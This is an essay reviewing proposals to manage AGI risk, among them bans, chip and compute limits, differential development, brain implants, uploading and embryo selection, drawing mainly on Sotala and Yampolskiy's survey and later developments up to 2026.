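Sotala and Yampolskiy dismissed giving up the technology more firmly than any other response, though they thought it might be the earliest one proposed. They traced it to Samuel Butler's letter of 1863, which they read as a warning that machines would destroy humanity unless people gave them up. But Butler also wrote, in a passage that Yampolskiy quoted, that machines could not eat us as we eat sheep, and would rely on us to deliver their young, nurse their sick and bury their dead. Yampolskiy listed this dependence among the reasons a superintelligence might let humanity live.

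*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) is the best-known modern call for relinquishment. Bill Joy was the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had helped write the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He recalled meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and hearing that people would soon turn into robots or merge with them. Kurzweil's next book quoted a passage on how people might come to depend on machines so completely that turning them off "would amount to suicide". The passage troubled Joy, and on the next page he learned that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but thought the argument needed an answer.

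Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines from molecules) and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, while the new technologies might require only knowledge, which small groups could acquire. Joy proposed to stop developing the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He expected enforcement to resemble verifying a ban on biological weapons, but on a far larger scale. Yampolskiy doubted that anyone could enforce such laws unless society adopted an Amish-like life without technology. Joy's own account of the danger supports that doubt, because inspectors would have very little to inspect if a small group needed only knowledge.

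Others gave different reasons for a ban. Weng and colleagues, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, feared that AGI would force society to replace its human-centered values with a mixture of human and robot values. They considered banning AGI either permanently or until someone found a way to settle the conflict between the two. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted, without advocating it, that disagreement over whether to build superintelligent machines would lead to a war that killed billions. Annas and colleagues used a similar prediction about genetically engineered "posthumans" to argue for banning human cloning and inheritable modifications. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that anyone who accepted this argument could also apply it to AGI.

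### Kurzweil's narrower ban and Hughes's objections

Kurzweil opposed bans on whole fields. In Communications of the ACM, he argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, for example, the way they could cancel a single project, because it results from a trend toward smaller parts throughout technology and many teams pursue it for different purposes. A ban, he said, would drive the work underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, such as terrorists.

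Kurzweil did support relinquishment "at the right level". He called this fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up certain dangerous lines of work while the wider field continues. Limits on publishing dangerous genomes could be one example. In 2005 Kurzweil and Joy wrote an article in The New York Times condemning the online publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they saw as a recipe for a weapon. They called for international agreements to limit such publications. These agreements would not affect most virology research.

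An equivalent for AI is harder to find. Yampolskiy mentions two candidates: limiting how intelligent an AI may be, and legally requiring that its memory be erased after every job. The first would require a reliable measure of machine intelligence, and the second would make many useful systems much less useful. Kurzweil was less confident about AGI than about other technologies. He thought regulation and partial relinquishment might not be enough, and that the best chance for the time being was to foster good values in society so that the machines it produced would reflect them.

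James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, shared Joy's fears but wanted worldwide regulation instead of a ban. Hughes (2007) argued in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that governments had never been willing to ban a technology completely if it also had peaceful uses. For nuclear power, they had set up an agency to promote safety and look for hidden weapons programs. A complete ban would also prevent defensive research, such as the work on smallpox or anthrax needed to develop vaccines, while some country or terrorist group might ignore the ban. New technology might also protect people from natural dangers such as epidemics and asteroids, so giving it up could be riskier over several decades than continuing.

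Hughes rejected both moratoria and permanent bans because they "cannot and will not be implemented". According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he also objected that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries, and that no clear line divides safe AGI research from dangerous AGI research.

The objection about other countries is strong against a national ban but much weaker against a worldwide one, and Hughes's own plan also depended on worldwide participation. He wanted international agencies to carry out surveillance and enforce their rules with sanctions or even military force. He thought the idea of a "facility" made no sense for AI, so the monitoring would have to extend throughout the world's computer networks. Hughes admitted that this might sound as quixotic as abolishing the technologies. If governments ever agreed to his plan, they could probably agree to a moratorium too.

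The lack of a dividing line is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's fine-grained ban than for Joy's broad one. A fine-grained ban depends almost entirely on such lines, whereas a broad ban can avoid the difficult cases by also prohibiting a good deal of harmless research. A broad ban is therefore clearer, but it gives up much more and would have more opponents.

### What earlier bans showed

The environmental writer Bill McKibben supplied several of the historical examples in this debate. He wrote mainly about genetic engineering but also wanted AGI research stopped, and he pointed out that societies had rejected technologies before.

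McKibben cited China, which gave up seafaring in the 1400s, and Japan, which gave up firearms in the 1600s, as evidence that a country can abandon even a powerful technology it already has. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. Their reply shows that such decisions don't last forever, but Japan did without modern guns for roughly two centuries, which would be a very long time in AI. The two cases are also poor models for AGI because each involved one government controlling its own territory, while other countries kept their ships and guns and eventually brought them to China and Japan.

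McKibben's modern examples included the insecticide DDT and CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. Western countries had abandoned both, which suggested that industrial economies could give things up too. Sotala and Yampolskiy's best reply was that DDT and CFCs have reasonable alternatives and AGI probably does not. A manufacturer could switch gases and keep selling refrigerators, but a country without AGI would have to go without what AGI could provide. Narrow AI might supply some of it, but they expected that share to be limited because they thought further automation would increasingly require an adaptability that narrow AI lacked.

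McKibben cited genetically modified crops as a profitable technology that some Western countries had refused, but Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that American farmers grow them widely. Refusal was also difficult because, according to Hughes, the World Trade Organization was about to rule that the European Union had no grounds to restrict imports of the crops, since it could not prove them unsafe. A region that refuses modified crops at least keeps them out of its own fields, whereas refusing to build AGI would not protect it from an AGI that somebody else built.

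Supporters of relinquishment also cited the ban on biological weapons. Hughes considered it a bad example, because countries gave up the weapons and kept peaceful biotechnology, including vaccines. That is a good reply to Joy, but it makes the ban a fairly good precedent for Kurzweil, who wanted to give up only the dangerous part of a field. The ban's record is mixed even so. The Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their weapons programs after 1972, and the treaty had no inspectors to catch them. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, partly to protect commercial and military secrets. (Hughes wrote that it withdrew from the treaty. In fact it abandoned the talks on inspections and remained a member.)

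### Changing the order of inventions

Even if nobody can stop a technology forever, people may be able to influence which technologies arrive before it. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. A government following this principle would want a vaccine to exist before the techniques for making the disease became common.

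In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combined the principle with the technological completion conjecture, which holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. If one group declines to develop a capability, others can still try, often by different routes and with better tools each decade, so somebody will eventually succeed. On this view, a ban on AGI can only postpone it, unless the ban is part of a general end to research.

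A technology that people have given up does not refute the conjecture, since somebody may still develop it later. The conjecture also gives no dates, so it is consistent with a delay of five years or five hundred, though these would be very different for the people living through them.

If AGI is coming eventually, it makes sense to focus on what exists when it arrives. Differential intellectual progress applies this principle to AI, aiming for safe superhuman AI to come before any other kind. Suppose safety research needs thirty years and AGI is twenty years away. The research could still finish in time if researchers worked one and a half times as fast, or if governments halted work on AGI for ten years. Bostrom's definition covers both approaches. The catalogs present faster safety research as much more promising than delay.

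*Democratising Risk*, a later critique of existential risk research, objects to the field's "apparent commitment to technological determinism", roughly the belief that technology follows its own course whatever societies decide. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats AGI's eventual arrival as a reason not to delay it. It applies less to Bostrom's principle, which is only useful if people can change when technologies arrive.

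### Limiting the hardware

Some authors wanted to restrict computers instead of ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, Berglas (2008) argued from genetics that the software for AGI might be small enough for a few clever programmers to write. The human genome would fit on a compact disc of about 700 megabytes. Only about 1.5 percent of it encodes genes, perhaps a tenth of those genes relate to intelligence, and humans and chimpanzees differ in about 1 percent of the gene-encoding regions. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.01 megabytes for the difference between a chimpanzee's intelligence and a human's. This estimate is very rough and leaves out any DNA outside the genes that affects the brain, but it explains why Berglas saw little hope of controlling the software.

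Making a processor, on the other hand, takes very pure silicon, complex machinery and large teams of specialists, so Berglas proposed making it illegal to build faster ones. He modelled this on the control of nuclear fuel. A bomb is relatively easy to make from enriched uranium, but the uranium is hard to produce, and governments watch it closely.

Berglas also saw a serious problem with the plan, because desktop computers could already understand speech almost as well as people, a task he thought occupied well over 0.01 percent of the human brain. A machine ten thousand times as fast as a desktop should therefore be at least as powerful as a brain, and engineers could soon build one. Linking existing computers together might even be enough. He wrote that governments would ideally reduce the power of new processors and destroy the old ones. Enforcing this would require searching every office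 and home, not just regulating a few factories. Yampolskiy thought the idea might be most useful for its shock value, which could draw attention to the danger. Berglas later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* made a better case that governments could enforce such a limit. It argued that Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips becoming rapidly more powerful and cheaper, depends on very few factories. Fewer than fourteen companies made most of the world's chips. Twenty could produce an older generation, but only five could produce the most advanced. A new factory cost about $3 billion in 2007, and the Taiwanese company TSMC was planning one for $26 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars. Such plants can use 60 megawatts of electricity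 and have clean rooms covering hundreds of thousands of square feet, so nobody could hide one the way criminals can hide a drug lab in a bathroom.

Branwen also cited a more encouraging precedent than most of McKibben's. Fewer than ten countries had nuclear weapons 67 years after Hiroshima, although many people in the 1940s had expected them to spread to one country after another. Branwen concluded that the most advanced technologies are much easier to control than simple ones that are decades old.

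Some evidence suggested that even a short interruption could have lasting effects. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit an area that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. Branwen expected the old rate of progress to resume and predicted that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes of storage by August 2014, but it bought only 33. The floods were probably not the only cause, because mergers had left the industry with three manufacturers and less competition. Still, if research had continued during the disruption, one might have expected the industry to make up the lost time, and it did not.

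Branwen drew only cautious conclusions from this evidence. Limiting chip production would raise prices and hurt poor countries most, and Branwen did not try to show that the benefits justified this harm. China was unlikely to join an agreement, since its government depended on economic growth and tended to see international agreements as tools of a system biased against it. If Chinese chip factories caught up, perhaps in the 2030s, an agreement among Western countries and their allies would no longer be enough.

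Branwen's aim also differed from Berglas's. Branwen wanted to know how governments could delay whole brain emulation, or uploading. Emulation would probably need enormous computing power, while an AGI built on better algorithms might need much less, so slower chips would make it more likely that AGI came first. This is awkward for Sotala and Yampolskiy, who cite Branwen in support of restricting AGI but regarded uploading as the most promising kind of enhancement. Aguirre (2023) later proposed hard limits on computation again in *Close the Gates*.

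### From "no precedent" to "not viable"

Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that relinquishment proposals were not viable. They argued that relinquishment has the same problems as regulation, but to a greater extent. They also argued that nobody had ever successfully given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI "for good", and that there seemed to be no theoretical reason to expect that anyone could.

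The lack of a precedent would be stronger evidence against a ban if many societies had tried one. Branwen noted that in sixty years nobody had made a serious attempt to slow Moore's law, and that governments had mostly subsidized it. None of McKibben's examples is as general as computing. Nobody may have tried because such technologies are too valuable to lose, which would be some evidence against a ban. But the value people place on a technology also depends on how dangerous they think it is, and in 2012 few people thought AGI was dangerous.

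No ban could ever be shown to hold "for good", because even one that had lasted two hundred years might collapse in the next decade. Knowing how long bans tend to last and what ends them would be more useful for deciding what to do about AGI. The historical cases contain some information about that, but Sotala and Yampolskiy used them only to ask whether the technology came back.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's premise therefore counts against permanent abandonment, but they rejected every proposal they had filed under relinquishment, including some that were not permanent. Weng and colleagues had suggested a ban that might end once there was a solution, and Berglas hoped to delay disaster "by a few decades or centuries". Sotala and Yampolskiy reported that Weng's ban could be temporary but did not assess it separately. They discussed Wilson's treaty under regulation, which they supported, although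 the treaty could also oblige states to prohibit dangerous research temporarily. They did not compare it with Weng's ban.

Another catalog did separate these ideas. *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (Turchin, 2014), a map revised until 2017, lists "freezing dangerous projects" alongside international bans and regulation as ways to control risk. It puts the relinquishment of dangerous science under a separate heading, "controlled regression", and includes slowing down other AI projects among the early steps toward friendly AI. But these entries are only a few words long and give no estimate of how long a freeze would last or what it would achieve.

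Early authors also valued delay differently depending on what caused it. Yampolskiy saw it as an advantage of confinement that it might provide more time, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the same of uploading. But when Yampolskiy called a ban a short-term solution at best, he meant it as a criticism. If safety research was the primary solution and nobody knew how long it would take, extra years should have been valuable whether they came from confinement, uploading or a ban.

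A temporary ban might still have failed. It would have needed the cooperation of every country able to build AGI, and a way to detect violations. Hughes's arguments about vaccines and asteroids are much weaker against a short halt, but his doubt that governments would agree to one still applies. If the ban were to last until a solution existed, someone would also have to decide when one did, and the companies waiting to resume would have a strong interest in that decision.

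If a ban stopped research but not chip production, it would also add every year to the surplus of cheap computers that Sotala and Yampolskiy feared, and could turn a soft takeoff into a hard one. Berglas's original plan would have reduced this risk by stopping both research and the production of faster processors.

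## Enhancement from 2012 to 2026: whether people could keep up with machines

Some writers on enhancement hoped that people could match AGI directly, so that machines would never gain a decisive advantage. Others wanted cleverer or better-motivated people who could solve the problem of building AGI safely. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention both aims but mostly discuss keeping up with machines.

To match AGI, people would have to keep improving for as long as the machines did, and a large share of the population would probably have to take part. Solving the safety problem might take only a few hundred exceptional researchers and a single large gain in ability. Verdoux, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, had this more modest aim in mind, and suggested that cognitive enhancement could turn mysteries, including existential risks, into problems that people can work on.

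Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves raise the worry that people who are better at solving problems are also better at building dangerous technology. It came up again in *SRG 4*, the notes and comments of a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where one participant proposed enhancement as a way to reduce existential risk and another replied that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas. Neither had any data. Whether enhancement reduces risk probably depends on what the enhanced people choose to work on, and AI companies would be eager to hire them.

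### Implants and the shrinking human part

Proposals for merging with machines varied in extent. Cade speculated about gradually replacing body parts with mechanical ones, while Turney wanted to link an AGI to a human brain so closely that the two became one entity. Kurzweil expected brain–computer interfaces first, then microscopic robots inside the brain, and finally full uploading.

De Garis thought merging with machines was pointless because a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that a hybrid would be almost the same as a pure AGI. As a hypothetical example, if the electronic part started out equal to the brain and doubled in power every two years, the brain would supply about 3 percent of the total after ten years and about 0.1 percent after twenty. Kurzweil, who favored connecting brains to computers, accepted de Garis's argument and thought direct connection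 would keep people level with AGIs for only a couple of additional decades.

Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that the effect on a person depends on what is attached to the brain. An extension built on the same basic architecture as the brain, and integrated with it gradually, might leave a person roughly human, with the same values as before. Connecting a brain to programs that work very differently could change the person a great deal. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of losing human values, but it doesn't address speed. They concede elsewhere that the biological part would hold back anyone whose brain was still partly biological.

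Bostrom worried that people might gradually hand over their skills to unconscious modules until they no longer experienced anything, and that those who did so might outcompete everyone who refused. The philosopher Susan Schneider made a related point to Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*. If microchips cannot support consciousness, someone who replaces enough brain tissue with them could stop existing. People who wanted to remain conscious could then enhance themselves only so far, while AI would have no such limit.

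In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave more practical reasons to doubt implants. Electrodes can move or cause infection and bleeding. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than comparison patients on verbal fluency, attention and memory. A severely disabled person might accept such risks, but a healthy one would want a very large benefit, and Bostrom could not see where it would come from. The eye already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, which has a region for interpreting them. Sending more data would not make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain improved too, and a device that could do the brain's thinking would already be an AGI. Bostrom also did not expect people to download knowledge from one another, since each brain stores concepts in its own way.

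Bostrom's figure for the eye leaves open whether an implant might speed up the brain's output, which is far slower than its input. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in December 2024, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behavior, from typing to competitive video games, runs at about 10 bits per second. They thought the limit lay in the brain, not in the hands or the tongue. If so, an implant would help people who cannot move but do very little for everyone else.

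Results from patients have so far fit that estimate. Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, put its first implant in a person in January 2024. The patient, Noland Arbaugh, was paralyzed below the shoulders and learned to move a computer cursor by thought, well enough to play chess and video games. Some of the electrode threads slipped out of his brain within weeks, and Neuralink had to change its software to recover the lost performance. That May, the company reported that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. By January 2026, it reported 21 trial participants.

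Other groups have tried to restore speech. In 2023 a Stanford team's system let a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles, produce 62 words a minute by trying to speak, compared with around 160 in ordinary conversation. It got about one word in four wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported up to 97.5 percent accuracy with another ALS patient. Synchron, a rival of Neuralink, threads its device through a blood vessel to avoid open brain surgery, and its patients mostly use it for simpler actions such as selecting items on a screen.

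These devices have changed patients' lives, and all of them restore something that illness or injury took away. Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute said in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* that replacing lost function was the only use that justified an implant. He added that people can upgrade a phone at a shop, but would have to go to a hospital to have old hardware taken out of their heads. If the electronics improve every year or two, having to go to a hospital for each upgrade is a serious handicap in keeping up with software.

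### Uploading and the bird that became an airliner

Sotala and Yampolskiy considered uploading the most promising kind of enhancement because it avoids surgery and doesn't rely on a slow biological brain. Researchers could record everything an uploaded brain did, change any part of it instantly, and move it to faster hardware. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on brain emulation, thought uploading was more feasible and more reliable than designing a safe AGI. An AGI might also learn human values by studying an upload, and the upload could correct the AGI's mistakes.

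The best argument for uploading is that it could give researchers more time to work on the safety problem. If the technology came before AGI, an uploaded research team could run at many times human speed. At a hundred times, its members would get a century of thinking from one calendar year and might be able to finish their work without trading safety for speed. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that such a team could also have tremendous power, so its members would have to be extremely trustworthy.

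Yudkowsky doubted that uploading would come first. He thought it should be easier to discover how intelligence works and build a machine on those principles than to upgrade a brain. His analogy was that working out the principles of flight and building a Boeing 747 was far easier than enlarging a living bird until it could carry passengers, while keeping it alive and healthy. Sotala and Yampolskiy offered an opposing analogy, in which someone who knows nothing about architecture and wants a sturdy house may do better to copy an existing one than to design a new one that doesn't collapse.

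The two comparisons are about different tasks. Copying a house gives you a second house of the same size, and copying a brain would at best give you a mind as able as the original, though perhaps a faster one. Making that mind much cleverer is the problem Yudkowsky illustrated with the bird. Brains did not evolve to be easy to modify, whereas programmers have to keep their own software modifiable. Uploads could at least experiment on copies of themselves and restore the original if a change went wrong, as Shulman suggested. But Hans Moravec, an early advocate of uploading, expected it to arrive after AGI, and thought uploads would be weaker than machines native to the digital world unless they became radically non-human.

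Yudkowsky's conclusion has held up better than the comparison he based it on. Companies built highly capable AI long before anyone could upload a brain, but they did it by training large networks on huge amounts of human writing, not by first working out the principles of intelligence. Researchers still understand only part of what happens inside these networks.

#### What copied minds might become

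Several authors feared that uploads would not stay human for long, even if the technology worked. Robin Hanson, an economist, argued that employers would want copies of their best workers and that some uploads would agree to be copied. These would soon outnumber the uploads who refused. Most of the population would then be comfortable with copying, indifferent to deletion as long as another copy survived, and not very interested in having children in the ordinary way. The pressure to copy would not come only from employers, since a nation or a family could also gain an advantage by copying itself.

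Shulman expected the same process to favor groups whose copies would sacrifice themselves for one another. If losing one copy did not count as death, an economy could create and delete enormous numbers of short-lived minds as demand rose and fell, and might outperform one that let each mind live a long life. Bostrom thought that people enjoy humor, love, literature and parenting because such dispositions helped their ancestors survive, and that these might be useless to an upload and disappear. In earlier work, Sotala and Harri Valpola considered minds that link up like the two halves of a brain and share memories until hardly any separate people are left.

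Sotala and Yampolskiy did not treat all of this as bad. Values have always changed between generations, and an upload civilization could enjoy different things from ours without having lost anything important. They also thought the evolutionary pressures might be milder than they seemed. They would have considered it catastrophic to lose nearly everything that has value for its own sake.

Theft is a more immediate danger. An attacker who seized the computer running an upload could replace the upload with a copy of a mind loyal to the attacker. With enough stolen personal information, the replacement might pass as the original. Malware already spreads to many machines very quickly, and a single flaw in widely used software could kill uploaded people on the same scale. This is a problem for any plan to use uploads as guardians, because an AGI skilled at breaking into computers would be able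 to attack them more easily than biological people.

In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that uploading could still give people more time, because uploads that already had some of the advantages of software might be able to control unsafe AGIs until somebody developed safe ones. They acknowledged that uploading research could also lead to AGI first, but they did not expect it to speed up AGI research very much.

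#### How far brain mapping has come

An upload needs a detailed map of a brain and a working model of what each part does. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium, an international group led from Princeton, published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex containing about half a billion connections, along with recordings of activity in many of the same neurons.

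A team from Google and Harvard mapped a similar volume of human cortex in 2024, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole human brain, about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, would produce about 1.7 million petabytes.

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the fly's wiring into a simple computer model and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, even though the model left out most of the cells' chemistry. But researchers can't learn everything about how a brain works from its wiring. Biologists had mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* by 1986, and nearly forty years later nobody had an emulation that reproduced everything the worm does. Human uploading in time to compete with the AI systems of the 2020s looks out of reach unless AI does most of the work, in which case uploading can't serve as a defense that is ready before AI becomes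 powerful.

### Drugs, diet and the choice of embryos

Drugs would be a much simpler way to make people cleverer, but they have had little effect. Bostrom expected only modest gains from nutrition and other existing measures. According to *SRG 4*, Branwen would not have been surprised if creatine, a cheap food supplement, added 3 IQ points in normal people. A randomized trial by Sandkühler and colleagues in 2023 found a small benefit at most. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century without anyone planning it, so a drug that added 3 points would be welcome but would not let anyone compete with AGI.

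Genetics seemed to offer more. Shulman and Bostrom examined selecting embryos for intelligence in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which MIRI had announced as a preprint in *New Paper* (2013). After fertilizing eggs in a laboratory, a process called in vitro fertilization (IVF), a clinic removes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA, predicts the future child's intelligence, and implants the embryo with the highest prediction.

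The expected benefit depends on how much the embryos differ and how many there are. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the predicted IQs of embryos from one couple follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half the figure for the general population. The expected gain is then

gain = 7.5 × *E*(*n*),

where *E*(*n*) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws exceeds the average. For *n* = 2, 10 and 100, *E* is about 0.56, 1.54 and 2.51. Choosing the better of two embryos therefore gains 4.2 points over picking one at random, the best of ten gains 11.5, and the best of a hundred gains 18.8. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blogger's account of the paper, compares 11.5 points to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

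Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten requires ten times as much testing but adds only 7.3 IQ points, because higher scores are increasingly rare. Medical Xpress (2019) reported similar diminishing returns in later simulations with 50 or 100 embryos. It also noted that the genetic findings apply mainly to people of European descent, and that the embryo with the highest predicted IQ might be the shortest.

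The weak point is the 7.5. One arrives at that number by supposing that a genetic test can account for half of all differences in IQ. Half of that genetic variation lies between families, where it is no use for choosing among siblings, so the standard deviation is 15 × √(*v*/2), with *v* the share of IQ differences that the test accounts for. Later authors used lower values. Gwern Branwen, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, took about a third as the limit for tests based on common genetic variants. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses 14 percent, an estimate from comparisons within families. The same formula gives these gains in IQ points:

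| Share of IQ differences the test accounts for | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (matches Shulman and Bostrom) | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| 33% (Branwen's limit) | 3.4 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 14% (within-family estimate) | 2.2 | 6.1 | 10.0 |

Real tests did worse. Branwen calculated that choosing among ten embryos with the best test available in 2016 would gain about 3 IQ points. But the median IVF patient has around five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Accounting for these limits reduced the expected gain to between 0.4 and 0.7 points. Branwen expected better tests to raise it, but never much beyond half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points.

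Companies began selling the service anyway. *How to Make Superbabies* names Heliospect as the first to offer embryo selection specifically for enhancement, and puts the gain at 3 to 7 IQ points, depending mostly on the number of embryos. Buyers can't easily check such numbers. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, which compares the companies' claims, explains that a score can appear to predict health because it picks out ethnic groups or families that did well for social reasons. Only comparing siblings shows whether the score can distinguish between embryos from the same couple. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* describes a study that modeled choosing among ten embryos to lower disease risk and found the reduction very small and highly uncertain in most cases. In 2024, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics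 advised that this kind of embryo testing was not yet appropriate for clinical use.

Even a perfect test would not shorten the time children take to grow up. An embryo selected in December 2026 would be born in 2027 and might finish a doctorate around 2053. If clinics had achieved the full 11.5-point gain from 2014, the first children would still be at school. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years.

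#### Many generations in a dish

Shulman and Bostrom thought a different technique, iterated embryo selection, could achieve far more. Laboratories would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs in six months or less, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Ten rounds might take about five years, whereas ten human generations take two centuries or more. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could raise IQ by up to 65 points. But IQ scores rank people against the rest of the population, so nobody knows what a score that far above everyone else's would mean in practice.

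The children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, and the laboratory would need many donors or careful screening to avoid the effects of inbreeding. The main technical obstacle is making human sperm and eggs from stem cells. *Iterated embryo selection*, an Effective Altruism Forum encyclopedia entry, reports that forecasters on Metaculus expected the first birth from such cells in 2036; a later version of the entry gives 2033. That would be a single birth without repeated selection, and a child born in 2033 would be 25 in 2058.

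Public opinion could be another obstacle. In the surveys cited, between 13 and 28 percent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom noted that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978, and became much more popular afterward. Branwen was less sure that a technique that works in principle will ever reach clinics, because people expected human cloning long ago and, as far as anyone knows, it has never happened.

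Gene editing would avoid the need for large numbers of embryos, but intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. Each edit adds little and carries some risk of damaging the cell. Researchers also generally know which variants are correlated with intelligence, but not which ones cause it.

### Making people better instead of cleverer

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that technology had made people increasingly able to harm humanity while their morals stayed much the same. They wanted moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to give people better motives. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested combining it with cognitive enhancement, so that people who became more capable would also become more willing to cooperate.

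Changing people's motives addresses the arms race more directly than any other route. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, less enmity between teams means less danger, and a treatment that reduced enmity might achieve this without inspectors or treaties. But nobody has such a treatment. Oxytocin, a hormone that seemed to increase trust, was a leading candidate until experiments by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2011) suggested that it made Dutch volunteers favor their own group over outsiders. Such an effect could make national rivalry worse. The experiments were small and later studies of oxytocin have been inconsistent, so the hormone's effects are uncertain and the research mainly shows how little anyone knows about changing motives.

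The bioethicist John Harris objected that being good requires the freedom to do wrong, which a treatment that made bad choices impossible would take away. He preferred education and reasoning. For AGI, a practical difficulty matters more. The leaders of a few companies and governments, whose motives count most, are unlikely to volunteer for a treatment that makes them less competitive while their rivals go without.

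### Enhancement as a use for a halt

The long delays would matter less if AI development stopped. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and suggest using the time to make people smarter. They think today's researchers are not good enough to make a superintelligence safe when humanity might not survive the first serious mistake. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, promotes genetic enhancement partly for the same reason.

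Yudkowsky's comparison with the bird does not count against this plan, because he had argued that an enhanced brain would lose a race to AGI, and a halt removes the race. The enhanced people also would not need to match a superintelligence. They would only need to be capable enough to design one safely and to recognize when a design was not ready.

The plan needs a very long halt if it relies on embryo selection. Even if selection started at once, the first researchers would begin work in the 2050s, and governments would have to keep to an agreement until then. Enhancing adults would be much faster, but no existing method gives adults a large gain in intelligence. Children selected for high IQ also might not want to study AI safety, and a decent society could not force them to. Some might prefer to restart AI development.

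Enhancement also faces opposition to changing human heredity. In May 2025 three organizations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing, because they considered it unsafe and saw little medical need for it. The moratorium would forbid one of the more powerful enhancement methods during the years when supporters of an AI halt would like to develop it, though it would not stop embryo selection.

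No government or leading AI laboratory had publicly adopted human enhancement as a safeguard against AGI by December 2026. Governments fund brain mapping and brain interfaces as science and medicine. The heads of AI companies come closest to the old idea of merging with machines. Musk has described symbiosis with AI as a long-term aim of Neuralink, and Sam Altman wrote in 2017, as co-chair of OpenAI, that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that Altman co-founded, and presented the technology mainly as a more natural way for people to use AI.

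## 2017–2022: what weakened the old verdicts

Sotala and Yampolskiy's doubts about enforcing any rule depended on how much money and equipment AGI would take, which they did not know. Between 2017 and 2022, AI companies partly answered that question when they built much more capable models, largely by using more chips.

### Larger training runs

"Compute" is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. At the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, it would have grown about sevenfold. OpenAI named better algorithms and more data as the other two sources of progress, but noted that compute is unusually easy to measure. Lawmakers later relied on this ease of measurement when they chose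 what would trigger legal requirements.

The growth soon slowed. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings. OpenAI's series had ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used an exceptional amount of compute for its time. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues studied 121 notable systems from 1952 to 2022 and found that compute doubled every 17 to 29 months until about 2010 and every 4 to 9 months after that. Even at one doubling every six months, compute grows about a thousandfold in five years.

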